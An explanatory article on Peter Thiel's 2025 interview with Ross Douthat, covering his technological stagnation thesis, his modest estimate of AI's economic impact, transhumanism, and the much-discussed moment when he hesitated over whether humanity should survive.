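# Peter Thiel's June 2025 Interview with Ross Douthat on AI, the Antichrist and Human Survival

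## Who was speaking, and what is Thiel's stagnation thesis?

On 26 June 2025 the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times* released an hour-long conversation between its host, Ross Douthat, and the technology investor Peter Thiel. The episode, *A Mind-Bending Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2025), covers technological progress, American politics, artificial intelligence, the future of the human body and the Antichrist.

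Thiel was born in Frankfurt and grew up mostly in the United States. He co-founded PayPal, a payments company that eBay bought for $1.5 billion in 2002. In 2003 he launched Palantir, a data-analysis company that he still chairs. In 2004 he became Facebook's first outside investor, paying $500,000 for about a tenth of the company.

Thiel also had a financial stake in AI's success when he talked to Douthat, and he had long known people who feared it. His venture firm, Founders Fund, invested in the London laboratory DeepMind before Google bought it, and *Interview with Peter Thiel*, conducted in 2026 by the conservative student publication The Harvard Salient, lists OpenAI among his early investments. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes him as an early funder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, which studies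 the dangers of machines more capable than people. He spoke in 2013 at the first summit of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and funds much work on AI risk, but the post says he had since largely left that circle.

Thiel broke with most of Silicon Valley in 2016 by supporting Donald Trump. In his speech to that year's Republican convention, which The Free Press reprinted, he recalled a time when the American government was "high-tech too" and contrasted the Apollo programme with nuclear bases that still ran on floppy disks. He later became a patron of JD Vance, now the vice president. Thiel admitted to Douthat that his original hope for Trump, a national conversation about why progress had stalled, was "a preposterous fantasy", as Jeet Heer (2025) reports in *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity*, a column for The Nation.

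Douthat is a Catholic conservative who converted at 17 and joined the Times as a columnist in 2009. His book *The Decadent Society* (2020) had already argued that rich countries were stuck, so he was a sympathetic questioner on the interview's first subject. In July 2026 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* announced it had hired him as a correspondent.

The episode runs for one hour and 23 seconds. According to the chapter list from The New York Times, stagnation and the case for taking more scientific risk fill roughly the first 15 minutes, including a few minutes on life extension. Thiel's political history and his verdict on Trump take the next ten minutes. Elon Musk's plans for Mars follow at 25:10, AI at 28:09 and the future of the human race at 35:23. After a short passage on Silicon Valley, the Antichrist comes up at 43:40 and takes up almost all of the last 17 minutes, more time than any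 other chapter. The Times reran the conversation on its technology podcast, *Hard Fork*, on 11 July.

The later chapters use some terms that need explaining. Transhumanism is the aim of using technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In Christian tradition the Antichrist is a deceiver who sets himself in Christ's place. Thiel uses the name for a person or system that rules the world by promising "peace and safety", a phrase The Catholic Herald (2026) traces to Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. The katechon, a Greek term from the second letter, is whatever holds back the Antichrist and the end of the world. Thiel had discussed the katechon and existential risk with the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (2024).

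### The thesis

Thiel's views on AI and on the Antichrist both start from an older argument that technological progress outside computing has slowed sharply since about 1970. Douthat opened by asking whether he still believed it. The New Savanna post *Ross Douthat interviews Peter Thiel, who is clueless* (2025) quotes the answer at length. Thiel said yes, but that it was "never an absolute thesis", only a claim that "the velocity had slowed". In his account, ships, railways, cars and aircraft kept getting faster between 1750 and 1970, up to Concorde and the Apollo missions, and then most fields slowed down. He has always made an exception for what he calls the world of bits, meaning computers, software and the internet.

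He first set this out at length in "The End of the Future", which National Review published on 3 October 2011, according to The Stanford Review's *Is it the End of the Future?*. Thiel argued that mastering one scientific field can take half a lifetime, so hardly anyone can compare the rate of progress across hundreds of them. He looked instead at results that an outsider can check. In a passage that Growth Matters' *Peter Thiel* (2011) reproduces, he wrote that travel speeds had risen for centuries and then "reversed with the decommissioning of the Concorde in 2003". He also pointed to the shortage of major new drugs and, above all, to American wages and incomes, which he said were broadly flat after 1973, the year oil prices quadrupled. He roughly reckoned that progress in computers and failure in energy had cancelled each other out.

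Wages are better evidence of stagnation than Concorde's retirement because they matter to nearly everyone. Concorde carried only a small, wealthy share of passengers, so its retirement changed the top speed of passenger travel much more than it changed how fast most people travel. But wages also depend on how employers and workers divide the gains from technology, so flat wages do not prove that technology produced no gains.

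In 2026 Thiel gave The Harvard Salient another measure of stagnation. He said universities produce about 100 times as many PhDs as they did in the 1920s. On the generous assumption that science still advances as fast as it did in the decade of quantum mechanics and penicillin, each scientist contributes 99% less than before. The arithmetic is right, but it measures effort per discovery, and under Thiel's assumption the total rate of discovery has not fallen.

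Many others share Thiel's basic diagnosis. *Has Technological Progress Stalled?* (The Scholar's Stage, 2022) calls it the starting point of "Progress Studies", a movement of writers and researchers who study how societies advance. Cowen published *The Great Stagnation* in 2011, and the economist Robert Gordon's history of American growth also puts the break at around 1970.

### Why a society without growth would be unstable

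Thiel does not think people could simply get used to stagnation. In the exchange that New Savanna quotes, he told Douthat that the middle class consists of "people who expect their kids to do better than themselves" and that it disappears when they lose that expectation. He added that "all of our institutions are predicated on growth". Governments run deficits and students take on loans because they expect a larger future economy to cover them. The 2011 essay made the same point about the housing crash, arguing that many bad debts can eventually be repaid in a growing economy but not in a stagnant one.

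Thiel argues that without growth, society becomes zero-sum. As he told The Harvard Salient, "people only get ahead by taking from each other". His example was inheritance, which causes little resentment when most wealth has yet to be created. In a static economy, it becomes the main way to be rich, and those without it notice. He contrasted this with *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book commissioned by the Club of Rome, which he reads as promising that a slower economy could still bring better community and health care. Inequality in the United States instead rose much more after 1970 than it had between 1945 and 1968.

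His student interviewer raised a good objection from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who argued that growth itself is destabilising because innovation ruins established interests and turns them against capitalism. Thiel replied that technology is "not a panacea" and that he claims only that many problems get worse without growth. This modest claim is easier to defend than a general link between growth and stability, since the two centuries of acceleration he describes also included several revolutions and both world wars. But it still rests on a correlation, as he acknowledged. Tax policy, trade and the decline of trade unions could each account for some of the rise in inequality.

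### The causes Thiel gave

Thiel told Douthat that progress slowed because people ran out of ideas, institutions became averse to risk, and people had what he called "very legitimate worries" that continued acceleration would end in nuclear or environmental catastrophe. His argument about the Antichrist later in the interview depends on that fear of catastrophe.

Thiel dated the start of the stagnation to the summer of 1969, which is, in the words Heer quotes, "when progress stopped and the hippies won". The moon landing took place that July, and the Woodstock festival began about three weeks later.

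The 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient gives a fuller version. Thiel separates a "nature" explanation, in which scientists have already made the easy discoveries, from a "nurture" explanation, in which the culture changed. Comment's *Hope in the Valley* places Cowen on the nature side. Thiel leans towards nurture, partly because it is more hopeful, since a culture can change back. He begins with "dual use", the fact that the same knowledge can serve peaceful and military ends, which the atomic bomb made impossible to ignore in 1945. He suggests that the slowdown came about 25 years later because cultural change starts in childhood, and the generation raised after the war on gentler books grew up to prefer "inner space" to outer space.

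Nuclear power is his main example. India tested a bomb in 1974 after receiving reactor technology from Canada and the United States. Thiel believes the test, much more than the accident at Three Mile Island, turned the US government against new reactors, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's real task is to stop the spread of weapons. He gave no evidence about the commission's motives. He also said that regulators had approved "basically no" reactor designs in almost 50 years, but the commission has certified several, including the one used at the two newest units of the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

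A decade earlier, he gave his most concrete and most easily tested explanation, which put more weight on regulation and less on culture. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, a March 2015 episode of Conversations with Tyler, he told Cowen that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". By atoms he meant physical technology such as transport, energy and medicine. Starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, while taking a drug through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cost around $1 billion. Failure in physical technology then drives talent away, which leads to more failure. He said no sensible parent would encourage a child to study nuclear engineering, so talented people go into software and the gap widens.

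Thiel told Douthat that opinion in Silicon Valley had moved towards his view. He had debated Eric Schmidt of Google in 2012, the investor Marc Andreessen in 2013 and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos in 2014, and recalled all three saying that everything was going well. Since then, he said, they had "to varying degrees, updated and adjusted". He linked this shift to the industry's turn towards Trump in 2024. This is only Thiel's account, and support for Trump is weak evidence that executives changed their minds about technology, since they had many other reasons to support him.

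### Objections to the thesis

Heer accepts that there was a slowdown. Left-wing historians and economists such as Eric Hobsbawm and Robert Brenner have also described a long downturn beginning in the early 1970s, but they attribute it to falling profits and how business and government responded. Heer writes that Thiel's cultural explanation "doesn't even pass the laugh test". He argues that the hippies lost to Richard Nixon, and that Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher later deregulated and cut taxes much as Thiel would wish, yet the stagnation continued by Thiel's own account.

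Thiel could answer that his complaint is about how laboratories, funders and regulators behave, which conservative election victories may not change. He told The Harvard Salient that in the 1950s and 1960s the Pentagon's research agency amounted to one official who knew 20 great people and gave them money. Formal applications and peer review replaced this system in the 1970s, and no later president brought it back. Reagan's victories therefore do not refute the claim about institutions, but they do count against the idea that electing the right people is the cure, an idea on which Thiel has spent heavily.

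The Woodstock date is harder to defend. It fails as a historical claim, and Thiel's case is stronger without it. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster and seven years before the festival, Congress first required manufacturers to prove that their drugs work. If the FDA is a main cause of stagnation in medicine, the caution began while the Apollo programme was still under way.

*Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation* (2025), an essay on a University of Washington faculty site, disputes the stagnation diagnosis itself. It argues that Thiel expects progress to come as large, visible breakthroughs, whereas most inventions recombine existing parts, and small improvements add up until they reorder whole systems. The smartphone, for example, combined telephony, microprocessors, satellite positioning and the internet, and AI grew out of decades of gradual work on hardware, algorithms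 and data. The essay also rejects a neat split between bits and atoms, because software now shapes logistics, farming, energy use and drug discovery. It describes whatever stagnation exists as "less technological than institutional".

Thiel usually responds to such arguments by asking for a number. He told The Harvard Salient that progress can mean plane speeds, cancer cures or income per head, "but it has to be measurable". If digital tools have transformed the physical economy, the effect should appear in productivity and incomes, and the Washington essay offers no figures that show it. The demand is fair, but it favours his side, because economic statistics capture free digital services poorly and a technology may spread for decades before it raises output. Thiel also suspects that anyone who prefers a measure such as happiness secretly agrees with him, which dismisses the objection without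 answering it.

The two positions are closer than the essay's title suggests. Both blame cautious institutions, and the essay grants that the United States struggles to build high-speed rail or nuclear plants. They disagree about whether the digital changes since 1970 are an exception to stagnation or large enough to refute it, and AI bears directly on that question. According to an AI-assisted summary on CEO Interviews' *Peter Thiel*, Thiel told the German media executive Mathias Döpfner in September 2026 that he had changed his mind about stagnation "to some extent", and that people now argue over whether AI is moving too fast.

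## How large did Thiel expect AI's effects to be, and how does that estimate stand?

Thiel told Douthat that AI was "more than a nothing burger" and "less than the total transformation of our society". His placeholder estimate was "roughly on the scale of the internet in the late '90s", and he was not sure that would be enough to end the stagnation.

That comparison implies a fairly specific amount of growth. US output per hour of work grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, then by close to 3% a year until about 2004, and economists credit computers and the internet with much of the difference. An extra 1.3 percentage points of growth a year for ten years makes an economy about 14% larger than it would otherwise have been. The faster growth faded after about 2004, which is consistent with Thiel's doubt that another boom of that size would end the stagnation.

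Thiel has played AI down elsewhere too. When the interviewer Peter Robinson asked whether it would strengthen the Chinese state, Thiel said the talk was "somewhat exaggerated" and described AI as a continuation of the computer revolution. At another event he asked an audience member, "Why is AI going to be the only technology that matters?" He said that if everything depended on the next generation of language models, a few companies would dominate. He found that future "uncomfortably centralizing", which is a reason to dislike it but not evidence that it is unlikely.

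He still supported developing AI because he saw no other source of progress. Complex's *Peter Thiel Hesitates When Asked if the Human Race Should Survive* quotes him telling Douthat that "the alternative is total stagnation" and that without AI "there's just nothing going on". He saw the public's fixation on AI as "an implicit acknowledgement" that little else was progressing. He also thought AI could be dangerous. In Conversations with Tyler's *Political Theology*, recorded in February 2024, he said that apocalyptic fears about it "deserve to be taken seriously". He has argued that dangerous technologies are worth developing because a society with no growth is even more dangerous.

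This argument works even if AI's effects are modest, but only if the alternative is very bad, and "nothing at all" is an exaggeration. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 90% since 2010. SpaceX, in which Thiel's own fund invested, made it routine to land and reuse rocket boosters. Both are advances in the physical world, and neither depended on the current generation of AI. They fit his milder claim at the start of the interview, that progress had slowed, much better than the claim that it had stopped.

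### Is intelligence the bottleneck?

Thiel disputes the claim that smarter machines will speed up science. Many people who expect AI to transform the economy rely on that claim, reasoning that faster science will speed up growth. He told Douthat that there had been plenty of smart people and that progress had been "stuck for other reasons". He suggested that the remaining problems may be unsolvable, which he called the pessimistic view, or that the culture may not tolerate "heterodox smart people" who run "crazy experiments". By his reasoning, AI that is only "conventionally smart" would add to a supply of intelligence that was already plentiful.

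The worry about conformity has a plausible basis in how developers build language models. They train the models on what people have already written and then adjust them towards answers that human raters approve of, and both steps favour accepted opinion.

In a 2026 interview with The Harvard Salient, Thiel gave examples of the obstacles he has in mind. Einstein was 26 when he proposed special relativity, but Thiel said only about 2% of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) now go to scientists under 40. He said he raised this in January 2017 with Francis Collins, then the NIH director, and got "a bureaucratic answer". He also said that as an investor in reactors and biotechnology he had found "a decent number of pretty good ideas", but that getting them past regulators was "wickedly tricky".

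One of his examples weakens the case. About six years earlier, Thiel had invested in companies developing psychedelic drugs. He expected them to get around the double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who received the drug, because patients can tell when they have taken a psychedelic. In his account, the FDA saw what the companies were doing and became stricter about side effects. But when patients can tell, researchers cannot easily separate the drug's effect from the patients' expectations. The agency therefore had a scientific reason for caution, and a cleverer company would have faced the same difficulty.

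His argument also gives too little weight to the number of unorthodox ideas AI could try. An unorthodox scientist needs a salary, a grant and colleagues who will tolerate years of failure. When the work needs only a computer, a company can run thousands of copies of an AI model on unfashionable ideas and discard the failures at little cost. The obstacles Thiel describes still apply to work that needs a laboratory, patients or a building permit.

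Thiel told The Harvard Salient that it was "shocking how little the universities contributed to the AI revolution", although their computer science departments were full of AI specialists. He concluded that private companies can still make progress when academic institutions are stuck.

### Musk's robots and the escape to Mars

Thiel judged people who forecast much larger effects by whether they acted as if they believed the forecast. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Says Elon Musk Doesn’t Understand His Own Robot Revolution* (2025) quotes Thiel's example. A few weeks before the interview, Musk had told him that the United States would have a billion humanoid robots in ten years. Thiel replied that in that case Musk could stop worrying about budget deficits, because "the growth will take care of this", but Musk kept worrying about them.

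The arithmetic favours Thiel. A billion robots would be about three for every American. In the 2024 fiscal year the federal government spent about $6.75 trillion and collected about $4.9 trillion, so about 37% more revenue would have closed the gap if spending had stayed the same. Three robots per person ought to enlarge the economy by far more than that. His case is weaker on taxation, because most federal revenue comes from taxes on personal incomes and payrolls, and robots that replaced workers would shift income from wages to the machines' owners. Gizmodo raises a related objection, that American wages have lagged behind productivity since the 1970s, so sharing the gains would require "radically different politics".

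Thiel did not accuse Musk of lying and allowed that he might not have thought it through, might expect a smaller economic effect, or might see "big error bars" around the forecast. Such uncertainty is a good reason to worry about deficits, since the government must borrow now and the robots may never arrive.

At a dinner in 2024, Thiel told Musk he would want to leave the country if Trump lost, and Musk answered that there was nowhere to go. Two hours later, Thiel thought he should have replied that Musk no longer believed in Mars, at least "as a political project". He traced the change to an old conversation between Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Each man said he was working on the most important project in the world, Hassabis on superhuman AI and Musk on making humanity interplanetary. Hassabis then said his AI would be able to follow Musk to Mars, and Musk went quiet. Thiel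 said Musk took until 2024 to absorb the point.

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography *Elon Musk* gives the more common version of the conversation. Musk explained that a colony on Mars would preserve humanity if war or an asteroid struck the Earth, and Hassabis added another danger, machines that surpass people and might decide to dispose of them. Hassabis was warning about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones. Musk later invested in DeepMind, partly to monitor it. In Thiel's version, the danger was that Earth's politics would follow the colonists to Mars, in the form of "the socialist U.S. government, the woke A.I."

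Thiel's claim that Musk stopped believing in Mars in 2024 fits only the political reading. Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 because he feared what advanced AI might do, so he had clearly taken in the warning about AI's dangers long before 2024. Douthat also objected that Musk might still believe in Mars but have decided to win some political battles at home first.

### Mathematics after the interview

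One result from late 2026 bears on the claim that more intelligence would change little. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Its computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The article also covers a dispute over credit with the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using AI to work on the problem.

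The second result came on 2 December, when Anthropic posted a five-page paper signed by its model Claude. It settles the invariant subspace problem, the question of whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The answer is no. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, published that month by the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that the model built a counterexample and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

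Mathematicians had worked on both problems for decades, and no regulator stood in their way. Thiel's two explanations, unsolvable problems and an intolerant culture, therefore leave out a third: some problems are solvable but very hard, and more intelligence solves them. The results also undercut the idea that AI can only be conventionally clever, because a model trained on accepted opinion constructed an object that generations of specialists had failed to find.

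But the obstacles Thiel describes matter least in mathematics. A proof needs no clinical trial, licence or factory, and a computer can check it. The results are strong evidence about what AI can discover, but weak evidence about how quickly discoveries in medicine or energy will reach people. They fit better with another of Thiel's forecasts, reported in *Forget the STEM safety net* (Angelo, 2026), that AI threatens technical roles more than creative thinkers.

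### The economy and medicine

The economic evidence is much less dramatic. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% when combined with the stock market boom. Much of the money goes on imports, which limits the effect. These figures mostly measure spending, and a construction boom raises GDP for a while even if nobody makes good use of the buildings. Productivity is the proper measure for a comparison with the late 1990s, and Furman called the signs of a productivity gain from AI "debatable and not large".

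On that measure Thiel's estimate looks too high so far. It may be too early to judge, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and businesses took years to reorganise around earlier computers. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* argues more broadly that the unequal industrial boom of the late 19th century brought widely shared prosperity only after the New Deal had rebuilt American institutions. On that reading, weak productivity figures today would be a poor guide to how large AI's effects will eventually be.

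Only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. This supports Thiel's old division between bits and atoms, because AI has spread fastest in businesses whose product was already digital. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. That counts against a rapid transformation, but the measure is crude because it misses larger gains at companies that had already reported some, and because competition may pass savings on to customers before they become profit.

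| Measure | Part of Thiel's estimate it supports | Part it undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes and invariant subspace results | AI is "more than a nothing burger" | Intelligence is not the bottleneck |
| GDP and productivity (Furman) | AI falls short of a total transformation | AI is already on the internet's scale |
| Business adoption (Fortune) | Progress is concentrated in bits | None directly |
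| Operating profit (McKinsey) | AI has not quickly transformed business | None directly |

Thiel cited dementia to Douthat as one of the failures of modern research. Treatment had begun to improve somewhat before the interview, though not because of AI. The FDA gave full approval to lecanemab in 2023 and approved donanemab in 2024, and both drugs modestly slow decline in people with early Alzheimer's disease. In lecanemab's main trial, published in the New England Journal of Medicine, decline was about 27% slower than on a placebo over 18 months. These drugs weaken Thiel's pessimistic claim but don't disprove it, because they do not restore lost memory.

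The length of that trial also explains why dementia is a poor early test of AI. A patient who started an 18-month course of an AI-designed drug on the day the interview came out would only finish it in late December 2026. This partly supports Thiel, since the delay isn't caused by a shortage of clever people. But the disease progresses slowly, and researchers need time to see whether a drug has changed its course, so less cautious institutions could shorten the paperwork around a trial much more easily than the trial itself.

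### Thiel's later position

By September 2026 Thiel had partly changed his mind about stagnation, according to an AI-assisted profile on CEO Interviews, though how much is unclear. The profile also quotes him as saying, "I don't think AI is the panacea for everything", in a passage about democracies that lack a convincing story of future growth.

*Peter Thiel lehnt jede KI-Pause ab* (Seyfferth, 2026), an article for the German site Dr. Web, reports that Thiel still rejects any pause in AI development and wants it to move as fast as possible. He also sees no monopoly among AI providers, which eases his earlier worry that a world built around language models would belong to a few companies.

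By contrast, Tuddenham (2026) reports in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow the pace at which models gain new abilities so that safety work could catch up. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly backed the call. In a lecture in Nashville that autumn, Thiel dismissed much of the public criticism of AI as an attempt to exploit the fact that the technology is "politically unpopular".

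That unpopularity fits poorly with his original estimate. Thiel had told The Harvard Salient that Luddites, people who want to destroy machines, are a symptom of a society in which "some actual progress is being made". By that standard, the hostility to AI suggests its effects are real. A larger effect would also change his case for acceleration. An AI on the scale of the late-1990s internet would bring limited growth and limited danger, so comparing it with stagnation is fairly easy. A much more powerful AI would increase both, and the stronger case against stagnation would not by itself justify going as fast as possible.

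## Why did Thiel hesitate over human survival, and how was it read?

The moment that drew the most attention came when Douthat turned from AI's effect on the economy to its effect on the human species. He said many people deeply involved in AI hope it will bring "transcendence of our mortal flesh", either by merging mind and machine or by creating a successor species of machines or altered humans that would replace humanity. Heer quotes what followed more fully than most reports.

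Douthat asked whether all this was irrelevant fantasy, hype, delusion, a way to raise money by pretending to build "a machine god", or something Thiel worried about. Thiel answered "Um, yeah", which could have been a reply to any of these. Douthat then said he thought Thiel "would prefer the human race to endure, right?" Thiel said "Uh", and Douthat pointed out that he was hesitating. Thiel said he didn't know, then twice began "I would" without finishing. When Douthat called this a long hesitation, Thiel replied, "There's so many questions implicit in this." Douthat asked more plainly, "Should the human race survive?" Thiel said "Yes", then added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems."

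All this took about 20 seconds, according to a 2026 editorial in the Christian magazine Comment, whose transcription has another pause just before the "Yes".

Thiel stumbled when Douthat asked about humanity enduring, but gave a one-word answer when asked about it surviving. The two questions differ slightly, since "endure" can mean to last in the same form, while "survive" only means not to die out. Thiel was most likely unsure whether human beings should stay as they are, and his next remarks support this explanation.

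### The immortal body

Stonestreet and Morris, in *Transumanism is a Christian Heresy (and a False Gospel)*, report that Thiel went on to describe the transhumanist hope of a "radical transformation" of the human body into an "immortal body". In a passage the philosopher Torres (2025) quotes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, Thiel compared this with cross-dressing and surgery on the sex organs, and said "we want more transformation than that". He said people should be able to change their hearts and minds too, along with the "whole body". Torres takes the passage as Thiel's own wish, which is a fair reading because Thiel had just said he wanted to "radically solve these problems", though by "we" he may have meant transhumanists in general.

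He then made the same complaint about transhumanism. *Do the Claims of A.I. Replace Orthodox Christianity?*, by the Baptist theologian Mohler (2025), quotes him saying orthodox Christianity's critique is that "these things don't go far enough". Transhumanism is "just changing your body", Thiel said, "but you also need to transform your soul".

Thiel had expressed this view more than a year earlier, when he told the British essayist Mary Harrington that transhumanism was "not radical enough" because it left out souls, according to The American Conservative's *Between Grace and Nature*. He also told her that the word "nature" never occurs in the Old Testament, and that the idea of an unchanging human nature is more classical than Christian. This helps to explain his pause, because if human nature is not fixed, one must decide what the human race would have to keep before saying whether it has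 survived.

The American Conservative accepts Thiel's point about nature but says he overlooks the Christian idea of creation. On that view, a created thing is meant to grow into a certain end, as an acorn grows into an oak. People may change a great deal, but the change should make them "more fully human". This limits how people should be transformed, and Thiel's remarks to Harrington and Douthat do not include such a limit.

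Earlier in the interview, Thiel had said that immortality was part of the project of early modern science, citing Francis Bacon and Condorcet. He argued that Christianity promised a physical resurrection, so science had to promise the same to compete. He recalled that in 1999 or 2000 PayPal took its whole staff to a "freezing party", which was like a Tupperware party but sold cryonics, the freezing of a dead person's body or head in the hope of later revival. According to Alexander Stern in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, he also complained that few millennials dream of living forever. Thiel thus sees the acceptance of death as another symptom of stagnation.

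Douthat objected that in Christianity God does the transforming. He said that a person who attempts it alone "with a bunch of machines" is "likely to end up a dystopian character", and he called the project at best "a heretical form of Christianity". Both men agreed that Christianity promises a new body and a changed soul, but they disagreed over who brings these about. Thiel gave human effort a larger part. When Douthat later said that God would eventually step into history, Thiel answered, "I'm not that Calvinist."

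Christians have long accepted medicine, so Douthat's objection depends on a distinction between healing and self-salvation. A drug that cures Alzheimer's disease is not heresy, and it is hard to say when a longer life becomes a false resurrection. But Thiel's own remark about the soul supports Douthat's objection. If a full transformation must include the soul, cryonics and research on ageing cannot deliver it, and Christianity offers little precedent for them.

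Stonestreet and Morris also accuse Thiel of Gnosticism, the ancient heresy that treats the true self as separable from the body. The charge does not fit what Thiel said about mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer. He told Douthat "I'd rather have my body" and said he didn't want "just a computer program that simulates me".

Torres argues for the same preference. A computer can hold two copies of an uploaded mind. If both copies were you and one was deleted, you would be alive and dead at once, which makes no sense. Torres concludes that an upload would not be you. The argument shows that two copies cannot both be the original person, but it leaves open whether a single copy could be.

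Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, defends transhumanism against Thiel in *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist* (Cannon, 2025), suggesting that "maybe he doesn't know enough Transhumanists". He writes that many of them already hope for "embodied immortality and exalted minds", and that most of those who favour uploading expect the uploaded mind to have some kind of body. This weakens Thiel's claim that transhumanism stops at the body. Cannon's theology also suggests a reply to Douthat. In it, God raises people as "joint-heirs" in divine glory, so human effort and divine action need not compete. Douthat, as a Catholic, would be unlikely to accept that.

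### What the "Yes" settles

Humanity could survive much as it is, survive in a transformed state, or give way to something else. Thiel's "Yes" shows that he does not want humanity to die out and leave nothing behind, and his next sentence shows that he does not want it to stay as it is. He clearly favours transformation, though he did not say whether people could choose to remain unchanged.

Thiel's view on replacing humans is less clear. Torres, a severe critic, writes that "as far as I can tell" Thiel does not endorse replacing people with separate AI systems. Thiel also wants to keep his body, which suggests that he does not want a purely digital future for himself, but not what he wants for others. Douthat had asked about a successor species, and Thiel never directly rejected one in the exchange that Heer quotes.

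Some people in AI do want humans to be replaced, so Douthat's question was reasonable. Torres cites the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who told Vox that he meets many AI workers who believe "it would be good to wipe out people". In June 2025, the month of the interview, the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella held a symposium in a San Francisco mansion on what he called a "worthy successor" to humankind.

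Transforming humans can also be hard to distinguish from replacing them. Someone who takes a drug that stops ageing is still plainly human, but someone with a new heart, mind and body might not be. If everyone made those same changes, altered humans could become a successor species. Torres goes further and says that transhumanists like Thiel "apparently" want a new species to "take over and rule the world", though nothing Thiel said in the exchange supports the part about ruling.

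### Where the reports differ

Several accounts leave out part of the answer. Mike Brock, a former technology executive, describes the hesitation in Techdirt's *Ideas Without Love* but never mentions that Thiel said "Yes". Complex ends its report at the "Yes" and omits Thiel's wish to solve problems. Torres ends the quotation one word later, at Douthat's "OK", but then describes the transformation Thiel wanted.

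Comment's transcription stops at "But . . .", and this changes the meaning most. A reader who sees only "Yes" and "But" will expect a reservation about survival. In the full sentence, Thiel says he would also like humanity to solve its problems. This qualifies his answer, because those problems include death and the solution would change what people are, but it does not take back the "Yes".

Know Your Meme's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist Ross Douthat Interview* reports that Thiel hesitated and replied that he wasn't "opposed to that", while Heer, Torres, Complex and Comment all report that he answered "Yes". The difference matters because a person can be unopposed to something without wanting it.

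Know Your Meme's *What's With All The Memes About Peter Thiel Being The 'Antichrist'?* (2025) also gets the order of the questions wrong. It says the survival question came "later" than one about whether the Antichrist would use the tools Thiel is building, but the chapter list from The New York Times shows that the discussion of the human race came first. Thiel and Douthat had just been talking about AI when Douthat asked about survival, but the wrong order makes it look as though Thiel was already flustered by an accusation.

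### How critics explained the pause

Heer finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that Thiel and other billionaires are "sick of the human species" and want to leave behind people they consider inferior. He points to Thiel's interest in cryonics, floating cities and Mars, and also to Mark Zuckerberg's cuts to philanthropy and Jeff Bezos's wedding in Venice, though these last two aren't evidence about Thiel. Thiel's answer is some evidence against contempt, since he answered "Yes" and said he wanted "us" to solve the problems, but he did not say who "us" included. Even if he wished everyone well, life-extending treatments might at first be available only to the rich, and Heer's worry about an elite that escapes the conditions everyone else lives with would then remain.

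Brock attributes the pause to detachment. He calls Thiel thoughtful and articulate but argues that "He loves ideas more than people" and was "genuinely weighing the intellectual merits of human extinction". Thiel's remark about implicit questions does sound as if he was analyzing a puzzle. Brock also has evidence from elsewhere in the interview, where Thiel recalled backing Trump in 2016 partly because nobody would be angry with him if Trump lost. This supports a general charge of detachment, but nothing Thiel said shows that he was weighing extinction. He may only have been working out what Douthat meant, and readers who learn that he then said "Yes" have less reason to assume the worst.

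Stern's explanation best fits what Thiel said. He attributes the hesitation to "a peculiar and particularly zealous faith in progress", not "genocidal psychopathy". Stern writes that Thiel wants humanity to overcome its physical limits, not to end. This explains why Thiel stumbled over "endure", turned quickly to solving problems and talked about an immortal body.

Stern is still highly critical. Borrowing from the physicist Ursula Franklin, he argues that investors like Thiel treat people as the source of problems and technology as the source of solutions. Thiel's phrase "solve these problems" gives this some support, because it makes mortality sound like an engineering fault. But doctors also treat many conditions as faults to fix, without holding their patients in contempt.

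Comment treats the pause as a sign of a wider loss of confidence. It calls the moment "a cultural tell" and links it to Adam Kirsch's book *The Revolt Against Humanity*, which describes how the idea of welcoming human extinction became respectable. The editorial criticizes the habit of treating limits, dependence and death as defects to correct, as Thiel did with death, but does not accuse him of hating people. However, one man's 20-second pause is weak evidence that powerful people doubt whether humanity should have a future. Lanier's account and Faggella's symposium are much better evidence. Stonestreet and Morris also reject transhumanism on Christian grounds, but they argue, contrary to Comment, that transhumanists at least assume the human race is worth preserving. They cite Musk's enthusiasm for having children.

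A simpler explanation for part of the delay may be the way Thiel talks. In the passage about clothes and surgery that Torres quotes, Thiel says "I don't know" twice as filler, though he plainly knows what he means. His "Well, I don't know" may have been filler too. Douthat had also just asked him five or six questions, and interrupted twice to comment on the silence.

### Spread and aftermath

Most people would expect an immediate yes to a question about human survival, so even a short delay looked alarming, especially from a major technology investor. The hesitation was easy to share because it was on video. Know Your Meme counted more than 180,000 YouTube views in four days, and the host of Straight White American Jesus' *Brad Unfiltered* recalled that the interview "was clipped endlessly".

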